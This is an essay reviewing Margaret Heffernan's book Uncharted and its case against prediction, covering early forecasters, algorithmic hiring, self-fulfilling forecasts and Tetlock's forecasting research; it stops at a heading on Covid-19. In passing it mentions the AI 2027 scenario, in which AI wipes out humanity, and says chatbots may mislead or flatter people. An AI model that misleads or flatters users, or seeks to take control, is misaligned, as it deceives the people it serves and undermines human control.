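# Margaret Heffernan's Uncharted and its case against prediction

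## The book and its publication at the start of the pandemic

*Uncharted* is a 2020 book by Margaret Heffernan, a writer and former chief executive, about how people and organisations should act when they cannot know what is coming. Heffernan criticises what she calls prediction addiction, a craving for certainty so strong that people keep buying forecasts from sources with poor records. She thinks forecasts and predictive software give false certainty, and that people who rely on them learn to accept a future somebody else has chosen. She recommends running experiments, imagining several futures at once, taking on projects longer than a lifetime and preparing for events that nobody can date. Researchers who measure forecasting skill dispute part of her argument, because some people forecast markedly better than others. Simon & Schuster published the British hardback in February 2020, just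 as the coronavirus reached the country, and from then on nearly everyone who read it had the pandemic in mind.

Heffernan came to the subject from broadcasting and business rather than statistics or economics. New Books Network's *Uncharted*, an interview about the book, begins with her career. She produced programmes for the BBC for thirteen years, then moved to the United States and went into business, running several technology companies, including the internet firms iCast and ZineZone. She later became professor of practice at the University of Bath, a title for people who made their names outside academia. Her earlier book *Wilful Blindness* (2011) was about dangers that people could see but preferred to ignore, while *Uncharted* is about dangers that nobody can foresee in detail.

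### The supermarket and the eggs

Heffernan set out much of the argument in July 2019, seven months before publication, in a fifteen-minute TEDSummit talk called *The Human Skills We Need in an Unpredictable World* (Heffernan, 2019). She began with an American supermarket chain whose leaders wanted it to run more efficiently. They got rid of the teams that had looked after meat, vegetables and bakery, and installed software that gave employees a task when they clocked in and another each time they finished one.

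Then a customer dropped a box of eggs, a child knocked over a display, and the local high school told every pupil to bring in a coconut the next day. The software had no data on these events because they hadn't happened when the managers drew up the system.

An efficient schedule assigns every paid minute to a known job, so any unforeseen job must take time from a planned one. Efficiency therefore helps to the extent that managers can predict what they will need. A bakery team with some spare time and knowledge of its own section, by contrast, can deal with a broken carton. Heffernan does not name the chain or say what the spills and shortages cost it, so the story illustrates the problem but does not show how often such systems fail.

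Heffernan's alternative is to move from "just in time" to "just in case". The talk's clearest example is banking. Banks once held much less capital than regulators now require, which was efficient until it made them fragile. The extra capital is wasteful in an ordinary year but protects the financial system in a bad one. Heffernan calls this approach robust and openly accepts its cost, which makes her case fairer.

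### Complicated, complex and certain to happen

The supermarket story rests on a distinction between complicated and complex systems. The Moscow sociologist Irina Trotsuk quotes it from the book's third page in *Excessive Faith in Certainty and Its Public Proponents*, a long review of the 2021 edition. A complicated system may have thousands of parts, but it follows stable rules and, like an assembly line, does the same thing each time, so managers can plan and control it. In a complex system, patterns exist but do not repeat regularly, and a very small cause can have a very large effect. Heffernan's example is the iPhone, which depends on raw materials and suppliers from many countries. This keeps the price down but exposes Apple to earthquakes, strikes, trade wars and political upheavals that it can neither control nor predict.

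Heffernan also claims that over the past twenty or thirty years, globalisation and constant communication have made much of life complex rather than merely complicated. This is less convincing than the distinction itself. Epidemics were complex long before container shipping, and Heffernan's own book includes the economist Irving Fisher, who announced shortly before the crash of 1929 that share prices had reached a permanently high plateau. If markets were already unpredictable in 1929, the internet did not make them so, though it may have made more of the world behave like markets.

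People can still know something about the future of a complex system. In the talk, the book and the interviews, Heffernan describes some events as "generally certain but specifically ambiguous", meaning that they will happen but nobody knows when, where or in what form. In the talk, she gives the example of central bankers, who will say that there will be another crash but not when or why. In a 2020 interview with the fund manager Aviva Investors, she applied the phrase to epidemics. They have always happened and nothing suggests they will stop, but nobody knows where the next one will start or which disease it will be.

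The phrase matters because it separates planning, which needs particulars such as a date, a place and quantities, from preparing, which needs only the kind of event. Heffernan's test, as she gave it to Aviva Investors, is to ask what one would wish to have been doing if the event happened, and to start doing it. The usual example is CEPI, a coalition that develops vaccines for epidemics that have not yet broken out. "There will be more epidemics" is itself a confident prediction, but Heffernan objects to forecasts that claim to supply the particulars.

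Technological determinism is the belief that technology develops along a fixed course to which society can only adapt. Heffernan objects to it on political grounds as much as factual ones. A company that describes its product as the inevitable future encourages everyone else to stop asking whether they want it. In the talk, Heffernan says that anyone who claims to know the future "is just trying to own it". In the book, Trotsuk reports, she presents the matter as a choice between surrender and participation.

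### Three parts and several editions

The book has three parts. The first, roughly a hundred pages, is the case against the usual guides to the future: economic models, historical analogies, genetic profiles and software that sorts people by type. One chapter is titled "Flukes and Mutations", which Heffernan explained in an interview with the business blogger Bob Morris (Morris, in *Margaret Heffernan on how to navigate the future*). She said that evolution moves by accidents, which nobody can predict, so nobody can know which unknown thing will change a society's direction.

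The second part of the book covers what people can do instead of predicting. Its chapter on experiments, "No Available Datasets", takes its name from a remark by Stacey Chang, who wanted to build a hospital without waiting rooms. The architects asked for proof that it could work. There was none, and Heffernan told Morris that there could not have been, because no data exist yet on something really new. This part also discusses scenario planning, in which people work out several different plausible futures. It includes what Heffernan calls cathedral projects, undertakings such as the physics laboratory CERN that their founders never expected to see finished. Simon & Schuster's description of the book also lists preparedness, the approach of death, and companies that survived near-collapse.

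The book's subtitle varies by edition. The British hardback, published on 20 February 2020, is subtitled *How to Map the Future Together*. Avid Reader Press published the American edition, Heffernan's *Uncharted* (2020), on 8 September with the subtitle *How to Navigate the Future*. A British paperback, Heffernan's *Uncharted* (2021), followed on 18 February 2021, and Trotsuk gives its subtitle as *How Uncertainty Can Power Change*. The paperback is about twenty pages longer than the hardback because Heffernan added a chapter on the pandemic.

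That chapter treats the year as an involuntary experiment. Companies that had long refused flexible working, which some of their managers thought would encourage slacking, sent much of their staff to work from home almost overnight. According to Trotsuk's summary, Heffernan found that productivity and mutual trust often rose, people talked to each other more and in both directions, and hierarchies flattened. This fits the book's argument, because managers had acted for years on a prediction about their employees without running the easy trial that would have tested it.

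It is weaker as evidence about home working, because there was no comparison group and almost everything else about people's lives changed in the same month. Trotsuk also points out that home working suits people with a spare room. Many others found it exhausting and did not want further experiments with the boundary between work and private life.

The chapter's other theme is how little many executives learned from all this. They "continued to see the pandemic as an interruption", Heffernan writes, and went back to talking and dreaming about a return to normal. Heffernan repeated the complaint in *Margaret Heffernan on embracing uncertainty*, an article for the consulting firm Roland Berger, in which executives put their hopes in an election, a new chief executive or a new technology. By contrast, Heffernan's web page for *Uncharted* mentions organisations that improvised, including Ford,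 which worked with designers and other manufacturers to produce 17,000 ventilators in a few months, and DACS, a British artists' rights society that reorganised itself to keep its members in income. The page says that those with courage and imagination thrived. That may be true, but a list of those who thrived leaves out any bold firm that experimented and failed.

### What reviewers made of it

Tim Harford's *Uncharted* (2020), written for the Financial Times, is the most useful early review and one of the warmest. Harford found Heffernan's book to be more an engaging ramble through people's attempts to predict, control or explore the future than a demolition of failed forecasts. Parts of it struck him as secular sermons, each with a story attached, urging readers to do what they already know they should. The book has few surprises and some slips. It misnames the physicist Marzio Nessi as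 "Mr Messi" at one point, and Harford had to reread a passage on healthcare several times to work out who was doing what, and where.

Harford still liked the book. He writes that good books of this type offer theory and evidence, while bad ones offer jargon and two-by-two grids, and that Heffernan does neither. She describes people in difficulty in detail, among them a Catholic priest who has fallen in love and the managers of Nokia after its phone business collapsed, and lets readers draw their own conclusions. Publishers Weekly's *Uncharted* (2020), a short notice that appeared in May, likewise praised the choice of case studies and called the book thought-provoking.

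Trotsuk describes the book in much the same way but judges it differently. Trotsuk calls it "not a scientific book" and says a good student could learn the same things from works with more reliable data and fuller references, but still recommends it as a first reading because it shows in clear prose how large problems are connected. Trotsuk's deeper complaint is about Heffernan's optimism. Heffernan writes as though everyone can choose between surrender and participation, but Trotsuk doubts that every person or nation has that choice.

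Harford and Trotsuk are both describing the book's reliance on stories, which limits what it can establish. Stories about a company that recovered, or a scenario exercise that got enemies into one room, show that such outcomes are possible, but not how often the same approach fails or whether a decent forecast would have worked better.

Financial Times journalists also put *Uncharted* on the fifteen-book longlist for the newspaper's business book award, chosen from more than 400 entries. The book was not among the six shortlisted titles that the Financial Times (2020) and its co-sponsor McKinsey announced on 23 September. Heffernan's *Wilful Blindness* had made the shortlist in 2011. The sales description of the American paperback, Heffernan's *Uncharted* (2021), calls it a Financial Times Best Book of the Year, which is separate from the award.

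### How much the timing did

Harford's review came out in February 2020 and does not mention the virus. It treats the book as sensible advice for managers, parents and people thinking of changing career. Within months the usual word for the book was "timely". *Media Reviews* (2020), on Margaret Heffernan's website, includes praise for its timing from Gillian Tett of the Financial Times and Matthew Taylor of the RSA, a British learned society. Andrew Hill, writing about the award longlist in a passage that Talking Biz News reprinted, said it would help readers prepare for a "Covid-shaped world". The day after the American edition appeared, McQuilkin and Chakrabarti (2020), in *How To Embrace The Uncertainty Of A Pandemic*, gave Heffernan most of an hour on American public radio to explain how to live through a pandemic. Heffernan had not yet written the pandemic chapter, so the book's reception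 had changed because of events rather than revisions to the text.

*Radical Uncertainty*, by the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, had the same lucky timing. It also attacks spuriously precise forecasts and came out early in 2020, and Hill's article pairs it with *Uncharted*. The New Statesman (2020) also related Kay and King's book to the pandemic, reading it as a guide to preparing when models and data are not much help.

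Some admirers took the pandemic as proof. Dialogue Review's *Outsourcing the human toolkit to machines is a mistake* argues that nothing could confirm Heffernan's thesis better than her having written the book in 2019, when nobody would have believed in a year of lockdowns. But the pandemic adds little support. Her thesis is that an epidemic will come at some unknown time, and a quiet 2020 would have been just as consistent with it.

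The general warning was not new either. The science writer David Quammen had described such a pandemic in *Spillover* in 2012, and in PBS's *How we can prevent the next pandemic* was surprised only by how unprepared governments were. In the Royal Society of Biology's *We're creating landscapes suited to the animals that transmit disease to us*, the ecologist Kate Jones said that researchers had long predicted such an outbreak. But Jones doubted that anyone really believed it would happen, and felt guilty about not having "shouted louder".

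Heffernan does deserve credit for a narrower claim, one that could have turned out wrong. In the 2019 talk, she warned that organisations built for efficiency lose the ability to adapt to the unexpected. Her page on the book describes hospitals and supermarkets that were running at full capacity when the virus came, with no room to change course. If that description is right, her warning held up well.

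The claim on the same page that no algorithm and no superforecaster (a person with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments) envisaged the pandemic goes too far. Envisaging a pandemic doesn't require predicting the month it will start, and Quammen had envisaged one eight years earlier, as had governments. Heffernan told Aviva Investors that the United States and Britain both had preparedness strategies, which officials then overlooked, failed to fund or, in the American case, disbanded. They had a usable forecast and did not act on it, which is the failure Heffernan had described in *Wilful Blindness*. The pandemic supports that earlier book at least as well as it supports *Uncharted*.

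## Heffernan's argument against forecasts and algorithms

Heffernan opens her case in *Uncharted* with three Americans who made a business of economic forecasting in the early twentieth century: Irving Fisher, Roger Babson and Warren Persons. Financial panics in 1893, 1896, 1901 and 1907 had shown investors how little they knew about the companies they owned. The telegraph, the telephone and the new discipline of statistics let people gather figures quickly and look for patterns in them. All three men had also been diagnosed with tuberculosis, which at the time could kill within weeks or lie dormant for a lifetime. Heffernan suggests this gave them a personal reason to hate uncertainty.

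### Three forecasters and one crash

Fisher, a professor at Yale, based his forecasts on the money supply. He thought that too much money in circulation would produce an inflationary boom and too little would produce a recession. The government didn't measure the money supply, so he looked for substitutes. He tracked prices, found that some rose while others fell, and combined them into indexes that he hoped would show the overall movement. Heffernan points out that Fisher had to pick representative figures without knowing what the whole economy contained.

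Babson started from Newton's third law, that every action has an equal and opposite reaction. He took this to mean that prosperity would always balance depression, with the steepest falls bringing the fastest recoveries. He drew elaborate charts of share prices, railway traffic, farm output and business failures, and ran a "normal line" through them to separate expansion from recession. He was also a moralist who saw booms as wasteful exuberance that people would later suffer for, so he urged restraint whenever markets rose.

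Persons distrusted theories of this kind. He ran the Harvard Economic Service inside the university, away from Wall Street, and searched the records for earlier periods with figures like the present ones. If he found one, he expected events to follow a similar course. But choosing which figures to compare involves a theory about which figures matter, and Heffernan asks whether Persons, by denying that he had assumptions, risked failing to notice them.

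Fisher had just made his remark about a permanently high plateau when prices collapsed on 24 October 1929. He conceded a slight retreat but saw nothing "in the nature of a crash", and for months he insisted that recovery was close. He held on to his shares in Rand Kardex, the company that had bought his card-index system for $660,000, and went bankrupt. The Harvard service did no better. Its staff forecast from precedent, and when they could find none for the crash, they fell back on the usual cycle and concluded that a normal, swift recovery must follow. They predicted one month after month until the service closed in 1931.

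Only Babson came out with a better reputation, because he had predicted a crash. He had made the same prediction in each of the two previous years, and he openly repeated it in 1929, saying "Sooner or later a crash is coming". Anyone who predicts a crash every year will be right when one comes, but an investor who sold on Babson's first warning would have missed two years of a rising market. In May 1931, Babson announced that the market had reached the bottom and that it was time to buy, but the American economy took another decade to recover.

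Babson's warning resembles the statements Heffernan herself recommends, because "sooner or later" is generally certain and specifically ambiguous. The warning gave investors a sound reason to keep some cash in reserve but was a poor guide to when to sell. The public still gave Babson credit for the timing.

### Incomplete, ideological and self-interested

Heffernan concludes from the three men's careers that forecasts are "incomplete, ideological and self-interested", a phrase Trotsuk quotes from page 23. They are incomplete because a model must be simpler than the world, so somebody has to decide what to leave out. By ideology, Heffernan means the beliefs about how the world works that guide this decision, which the forecaster may hold without noticing. Babson's belief that excess brings punishment is an obvious example. Forecasts are self-interested because forecasters have customers. Fisher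 had his fortune in shares, Babson had a reputation as a contrarian to maintain, and the Harvard service sold its advice to an elite that may not have wanted bad news.

These faults are worse in combination, because gaps in the data leave forecasters free to choose, and they have favourite theories and incomes to protect when they do. Heffernan accuses the whole industry of "terrorizing us with uncertainty and taunting us with certainty".

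The example of three men and one crash does not show that forecasting always fails, though. Incompleteness is the weakest of the charges, since a road map is also incomplete but still useful. The psychologist Stuart Ritchie, who reviewed the book for UnHerd, thought Heffernan went too far when she wrote that "the future is unknowable", because doctors can usefully predict some heart attacks. The charges of ideology and self-interest are more serious, but they are reasons to publish assumptions and check results. Heffernan seems to accept this, since Ritchie reports that she praises the psychologist Philip Tetlock for using scores to hold forecasters to account.

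People outside economics also use Persons's method when they treat a new problem as a repeat of an old one. According to Ritchie, Heffernan argues that the British army overgeneralised from the insurgency in Northern Ireland when it predicted the course of a very different one in Iraq. Ritchie connects this with what psychologists call the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are alike because they have the same name. A historical analogy can suggest what to look for, but somebody then has to check whether the two cases are alike in more than name.

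### From forecasts to algorithms

Heffernan finds the same faults in predictive software. In INET's *Is Silicon Valley Nudging Us Towards an Authoritarian Future?*, a review that draws on a podcast interview with her, she warns that algorithms often reflect little more than their makers' biases and errors. This matters when police, employers and mortgage lenders rely on them. Trotsuk quotes a blunter version of the warning, that automated systems "merely speed up bias, errors, short-term thinking and flaky assumptions".

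Selective data can ruin a prediction even when the programmers make no mistakes. Heffernan's 2019 essay *Technology, Legitimacy & Social Justice* gives the example of software trained on photographs of prisoners to recognise a "criminal face". The photographs show only people who were caught and jailed, not criminals who got away, so at best the software can learn what convicted people look like.

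Heffernan's main example is hiring. Amazon built a system to select job applicants and trained it on records of past employees, who were overwhelmingly men, so it preferred men. Amazon's staff spent two years trying to correct this and then gave up. She also cites the writer Cathy O'Neil's finding that software used by fast-food companies screened out applicants with any hint of past mental illness, which American disability law forbids. Claims that the software was a trade secret stalled attempts to investigate. Heffernan complains that such tools turn applicants into "simplistic, reductive versions of whole people" and judge them by benchmarks they can't see.

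But human managers have prejudices too. Amazon's staff could test their system and find the bias, which is harder to do with a manager's intuition. In her examples, Heffernan doesn't compare the software with the people it replaced, so they can't show that it made hiring less fair overall.

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz has a better argument for treating software differently. In *Prophecy*, a podcast about her book of the same name, Véliz and Green (2026) discuss what happens when most employers use much the same algorithm or data. Suppose that ten employers each have an even chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. The chance that all ten reject her is about one in a thousand if they judge independently, but one in two if they all follow the same program. If they all reject her, she stays unemployed, and the company that made the program can count her as a correct prediction,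 because nobody has hired her and found evidence that the program was wrong.

Heffernan also argues that people who hand a task to a machine get worse at it and then depend on the machine more. In QRCA's *An Interview with Margaret Heffernan*, she calls this the technology paradox. Her example, in Trotsuk's summary, is satellite navigation, which leaves drivers less familiar with their own neighbourhoods and more anxious about finding the way. Losing some skills, such as long division, hardly matters, but the loss does matter when the machine can fail and somebody must take over, as in the supermarket that had disbanded its bakery team before the eggs broke.

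In the same interview, Heffernan says that thirty years of trying to predict everything from data have not worked, and that technology companies are now moving towards making people do what they want. As evidence of the failure, she has cited Amazon's recommendations of books she has already read or couldn't stand. This is weak evidence, because a bad recommendation costs Amazon almost nothing. But the move from predicting behaviour to directing it doesn't depend on how good the predictions are, and it leads to the part of her argument that matters most for AI.

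### Forecasts that help themselves come true

Heffernan argues that a forecaster who speaks with enough confidence can change what happens. Someone with authority announces a future as settled, and listeners worry about being left behind and stop asking whether they want it. They buy the product, reorganise the company or drop the proposed law, which makes the announced future more likely. Heffernan says such forecasts "recruit us into an army of believers", and she sums up the process on page 33: "The more we believe, the less we question, the more probable the forecast becomes."

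She had been making this case since 2019, when she gave a BBC talk called *The Myth of Inevitability*. Her essay from that year attacks what she calls the propaganda of inevitability. It quotes the head of Axon, the company formerly named Taser, who defended facial recognition cameras by saying that the police were going to have such technologies and would need them. This sounds like a forecast, but Axon sells equipment to the police, and voters and legislators can decide whether the police get the cameras. Heffernan wants the public to help set the limits and companies to explain their products in plain English first.

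Forecasts about jobs are her best-known target. Ritchie's review quotes a 2013 forecast by researchers at the Oxford Martin School that machines would have taken 35% of jobs by 2035. Heffernan objects to the precision of the date and the percentage, and says that the media discussion "projected inevitability onto what was no more than a hypothesis".

The prediction as Ritchie quotes it is unfair to the researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. They estimated how many jobs could be automated, based on what machines might be able to do. How many jobs are actually automated also depends on wages, the cost of the equipment, the law, and whether customers will tolerate the result. This correction strengthens Heffernan's complaint about the public discussion, because by the time Ritchie quoted the estimate, it had become a prediction of what will happen.

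Driverless cars are a harder case for her. INET's reviewer mocks Silicon Valley for forever promising them by some new date, and the early dates were wrong. But the enthusiasts had a point about the technology, since in 2026 driverless taxis carry paying passengers in a number of American and Chinese cities, though almost everyone else still drives. Belief that driverless cars were inevitable brought in money, but engineers still had to make the cars recognise cyclists. The forecasts may have done more harm to the alternatives, because a city council that expects driverless taxis next year has an excuse not to buy buses. Trotsuk lists public transport among the subjects on which talk of inevitability discouraged questions.

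Heffernan's opening chapter shows that confident forecasts don't always bring about the future they predict. Fisher was famous, certain, and had a large audience that wanted to believe him, but the plateau he predicted collapsed within weeks. The Harvard service's repeated predictions of recovery didn't produce one. Heffernan even wonders whether its optimism contributed to the crash, which would mean its forecasts helped cause the opposite of what they predicted. Confidence seems to bring a future about mainly when the outcome depends on the listeners' choices and the speaker has the money or power to influence them.

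Ritchie adds a case from the pandemic in which a prediction delayed action. The British government believed that each restriction had one best moment and that people would tire of a lockdown that began too early, so it held off for at least nine days while the virus spread. In Ritchie's view, no research on human behaviour could have supported such exact timing.

### The argument in the AI debate

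In *Resistance Is Futile*, published in The Convivial Society in 2021, the American writer L. M. Sacasas quoted Heffernan's remark that the goal of such talk "isn't participation, but submission", and added examples of his own. In one, Phil Libin, then head of the software company Evernote, made a "firm prediction" about Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a built-in display. Libin said that going without such glasses would seem barbaric within as little as three years, but the product failed. More broadly, Sacasas argues, drawing on the historian Thomas Misa, that people forget failed technologies and rejected alternatives, so the technologies that remain look as though they were bound to succeed.

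Sacasas returned to Heffernan in 2025 to write about AI. The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* describes Ohio State University requiring students to use AI and Purdue University making "AI competency" a condition of graduation. Software companies were also adding AI features that nobody had asked for. Sacasas finds it curious that people who call AI inevitable work so hard to impose it. It is fair to ask people selling AI why they do this, but their effort proves less than he suggests. Universities also require students to learn to write, and nobody thinks writing would otherwise die out. Many students had started using chatbots before any university told them to.

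Heffernan's recent remarks on AI are milder than this. In her February 2025 article for Roland Berger, she tells executives to "beware miracle cures, and their evangelists", but she says AI shows promise and is not necessarily out of bounds. She wants people to understand a decision well enough to accept it even when they disagree, which she finds hard to achieve with AI. She therefore advises executives to ask who benefits from a system's proposal and who gets hurt. She also complains that automated recruitment screens out unusual applicants just when employers need original minds.

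The article quotes a short passage from Heffernan's next book, *Embracing Uncertainty* (2025), about artists, who carry on without knowing how their work will turn out. Heffernan wants everyone to become "creative actors in our own future". Her later newsletter post *When Super-Chickens Started to Roost* is angrier, though it is more about the technology industry than about AI. It recalls a 2014 meeting of start-up founders at which an investor said that getting rid of doctors would fix everything wrong with healthcare. He then turned to teachers and lawyers. Heffernan suggests that democracy might be the next target.

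Véliz has given the argument its fullest philosophical form. She uses J. L. Austin's idea of a speech act, a sentence that does something instead of describing the world, as when an official marries a couple by pronouncing them married. Véliz says in McBrien, Véliz and Patja's *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (2026) that many predictions are "veiled commands". If a rating agency says that a country is heading for trouble, investors pull out and cause the trouble. The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets*, which introduces another interview with her, applies this to executives who say that AI will be doing your job next year. Companies that believe them buy the product and reorganise around it.

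Véliz separates predictions about things from predictions about people. A forecast doesn't change whether it rains, but a student who hears that she will fail may give up. Véliz therefore accepts weather forecasts, statistics about whole populations, and the use of AI to find promising antibiotics, which scientists then test. She objects to predictions used to decide whether a particular person gets a job, a grant or bail. This distinction is more precise than Heffernan's general attack on forecasting, and lawmakers could act on it.

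Heffernan overreaches when she says that AI is nothing but a prediction machine and treats that as the main ethical problem with it. A language model predicts the next word in a sentence, which is different from forecasting next year's unemployment. Ritchie makes a similar point about his own field, where researchers say one variable "predicts" another even when they measured both at the same time. A chatbot may still mislead or flatter people, but those faults don't come from claiming to know the future.

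### Forecasts that warn

Some people make forecasts hoping to be wrong. A doctor who tells a smoker what smoking is likely to do to him wants him to stop, and the epidemiologists who warned of a pandemic wanted governments to prepare. In such cases, a confident prediction can start an argument about what to do.

The dispute over *AI 2027* is about whether a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published the scenario in April 2025. It describes AI companies automating their own research while the United States and China race each other. In one ending AI wipes out humanity, and in the other people slow down and keep control. They presented it as their best guess about the future, not as a recommendation. Some critics replied that such a vivid story about a race might persuade governments to start one. This is the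 mechanism Heffernan describes, except that it works through fear instead of salesmanship.

Véliz is suspicious of forecasts of extinction in general. She told Green that people play the existential threat like a trump card, and that some philosophers have used it to argue for total surveillance. She also thinks that talk of extinction makes AI look more powerful than it is and distracts from present harms. Fear can be used to excuse bad policy. But Véliz supports her view by saying that machines smarter than humans are very far away. That is itself a prediction about AI, and the technology's progress during 2026 has made it less plausible.

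Heffernan's own advice gives a better way to judge *AI 2027*. She tells readers to treat predictions as "invitations for defiance" and to ask whether they want the future being predicted. *AI 2027* suits this approach because it has two endings, one of them reached by slowing down, whereas an executive who says that everyone will soon use AI for everything describes only one future.

The two kinds of forecast are also hard to score. If governments heed a warning and the disaster never happens, the people who gave it look like poor forecasters, while a salesman looks like a good forecaster if his customers do as he predicted. Counting hits and misses is a fairer test of foresight when the forecaster doesn't influence the event.

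## How far ahead forecasters can see

Heffernan got the idea for *Uncharted* from people who kept asking her what would happen in the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election. In an interview, *Our Mental Models For Trying To Forecast The Future Just Don’t Work* (Bryant, 2021), she said they seemed to imagine an envelope with the answer inside, which a few people could sneak a look at, but that no such envelope exists.

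People who study forecasting agree with Heffernan that nobody can be certain what will happen. Good forecasters claim only to estimate the odds of events better than other people do, and they let others check their estimates. Ritchie, who objected in UnHerd to her word "unknowable", thinks Heffernan half agrees with them. She recommends humility, which Tetlock's forecasters practise by stating their doubts as percentages and having those percentages scored.

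### Keeping score

Tetlock grades forecasters with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance. If it happens, she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, she scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so one miss adds as much to her total as sixteen successes. If she is right about the odds, such events happen eight times in ten and her average is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

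Under this rule, a forecaster gets her best average score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes 80% but says 100% to sound impressive, she scores 0 eight times in ten and 1 the other two, which averages 0.20. If she says 60% to be safe, she also averages 0.20. Babson's "sooner or later a crash is coming" couldn't be scored, because it has no date.

In June 2016, superforecasters gave Leave a 23% chance of winning the Brexit referendum. When Leave won, they got a Brier score of 0.59 on that question, where lower is better, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. But events with a 23% chance should happen nearly a quarter of the time, so only a long run of questions can distinguish a bad forecaster from an unlucky one.

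Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, an agency that funds research for American intelligence. The project recruited thousands of online volunteers to answer hundreds of questions about world politics, and called the best 2% superforecasters. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, about 70% of superforecasters kept that status the following year, and the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65 across all the forecasters. If the superforecasters had reached the top by luck, most would have lost that status the next year.

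IARPA had hoped that a team might beat the simple average of the crowd by 20% in the first year and 50% in the fourth. Tetlock (2015) told a seminar, recorded in *Edge Master Class 2015*, that his team passed the fourth-year target in the first year. An hour of training in probability improved volunteers' accuracy by about 10% over the following year. According to a companion post by AI Impacts, a forecaster who says 80% and is right 80% of the time would have come roughly in the middle of the field, while the best superforecasters did about as well as someone who says 93% and is right 93% of the time.

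Forecasting skill exists, and people can measure it. Heffernan also gives a figure for how far ahead it reaches.

### Where the 400 days come from

Heffernan told Bryant that Tetlock's early research showed the most rigorous forecasters could see about 400 days ahead "at the most", and less rigorous ones about 150. She gave the same figures to Aubrey in *How to Thrive in Uncharted Times*. Her argument relies heavily on them. Managers learn to forecast, plan and execute, and she concludes that if forecasts are unreliable beyond a year or so, most long-range planning has no basis.

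The most likely source is a remark Tetlock made at that 2015 seminar. His colleague Mark Steyvers had plotted how many real events forecasters caught at each level of false alarms. Tetlock said that on those curves, superforecasters did about as well 400 days ahead as regular people did about 80 days ahead. Neither that remark nor a similar comparison in his book *Superforecasting* gives the figure of 150 days. According to AI Impacts, which cites page 94, the book says superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

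Neither yields a limit on how far ahead forecasters can see. Tetlock was comparing two groups of people, which he explained with an optician's chart. If one person can read at twenty feet what another can read only at four, the first has better eyes, but this doesn't show how far away the letters become illegible. The tournament couldn't have shown a limit anyway, because its questions mostly ran from a few months to a year. AI Impacts adds that the graph behind the 400-day remark is hard to interpret.

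Heffernan could have found better support elsewhere in Tetlock's work. On page 243 of *Superforecasting* he wrote that in his earlier research the accuracy of experts "declined toward chance five years out", and that nobody had shown that political or economic forecasters could predict anything ten years ahead beyond the obvious. That research covered 284 experts and 27,450 predictions. The sceptical Communications of the ACM column *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future* summarises it as showing that experts do no better than random guessing, which is how many people remember it. Tetlock has since rejected that summary. His experts did beat chance, though they struggled to beat well-read outsiders and simple extrapolation.

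How much accuracy drops with distance also depends on what people ask. The blogger niplav analysed forecasts on two public websites, Metaculus and PredictionBook, and found that early forecasts on any one question were worse than late ones. But forecasts on long-range questions were about as accurate as those on short-range questions, probably because people who write questions about the distant future choose things that change slowly enough to be worth asking about. A single forecasting limit in days can't apply to both a share price and the size of a country's population.

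Heffernan's practical warning holds even without her 400-day figure. A firm whose five-year plan depends on a particular government being in office and a particular oil price needs forecasts that Tetlock's experts couldn't reliably make. But "400 days" sounds like a measured limit, and given her case against prediction, Heffernan should be suspicious of a round, precise figure about the future.

### Twenty-five years later

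Tetlock had meanwhile begun a more direct test. In 1988 he asked a small group how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. He asked a second group in 1997, adding questions about secessions and border changes. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024).

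The questions were chosen to cover events that are rare but do happen. India, Pakistan and North Korea all became declared nuclear powers in the period, and nine of the forty border questions ended in a change. Somebody who knew the overall frequency of change in advance and gave every nuclear question that probability would have scored about 0.08. Educated generalists did better, averaging 0.057, and specialists in proliferation did better still, at 0.034. When the specialists put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the generalists, so their better scores didn't come simply from raising more alarms.

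On questions about borders, specialists were no more accurate than generalists, with an average error of 0.097 against 0.092. Both groups did better than the fixed-frequency guess, which scored about 0.13, but error grew two and a half times as fast as it did on the nuclear questions as forecasts looked further ahead. Specialists may have been able to foresee nuclear weapons programmes because these take years and need reactors or centrifuges, whereas a secession can depend on one referendum.

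This is enough to refute the strong form of Heffernan's claim, that nobody can usefully forecast beyond a year or so, but it shows little else. The 1988 group had thirteen members, four of them specialists, and the 1997 group had thirty-four. They spent about a minute on each country, using a scale with no options between 0 and 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they biased the test by "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

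For a reader of *Uncharted*, the most interesting questions Tetlock and colleagues asked are about nuclear war. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of somebody using a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5%, and the generalists put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists got the better score. The researchers calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the generalists, 0.85 against 0.73. A forecaster who plays down the risk of a catastrophe can therefore have an excellent record until it happens. Tetlock and colleagues suggest switching to a logarithmic score for such dangers, because it penalizes far more heavily anyone who gave a tiny probability to something that then happened.

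The same paper uses a formula to quantify Heffernan's "generally certain but specifically ambiguous". If an event has a probability *f* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. At 1% a year, the chance is 63.4% over a century. The forecasters in the study tended to raise their estimates too little as the period lengthened. An epidemic can be unlikely this year but likely within a working lifetime. Someone with a rough estimate of *f* knows more than that an epidemic will happen eventually.

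### What superforecasters saw of Covid-19

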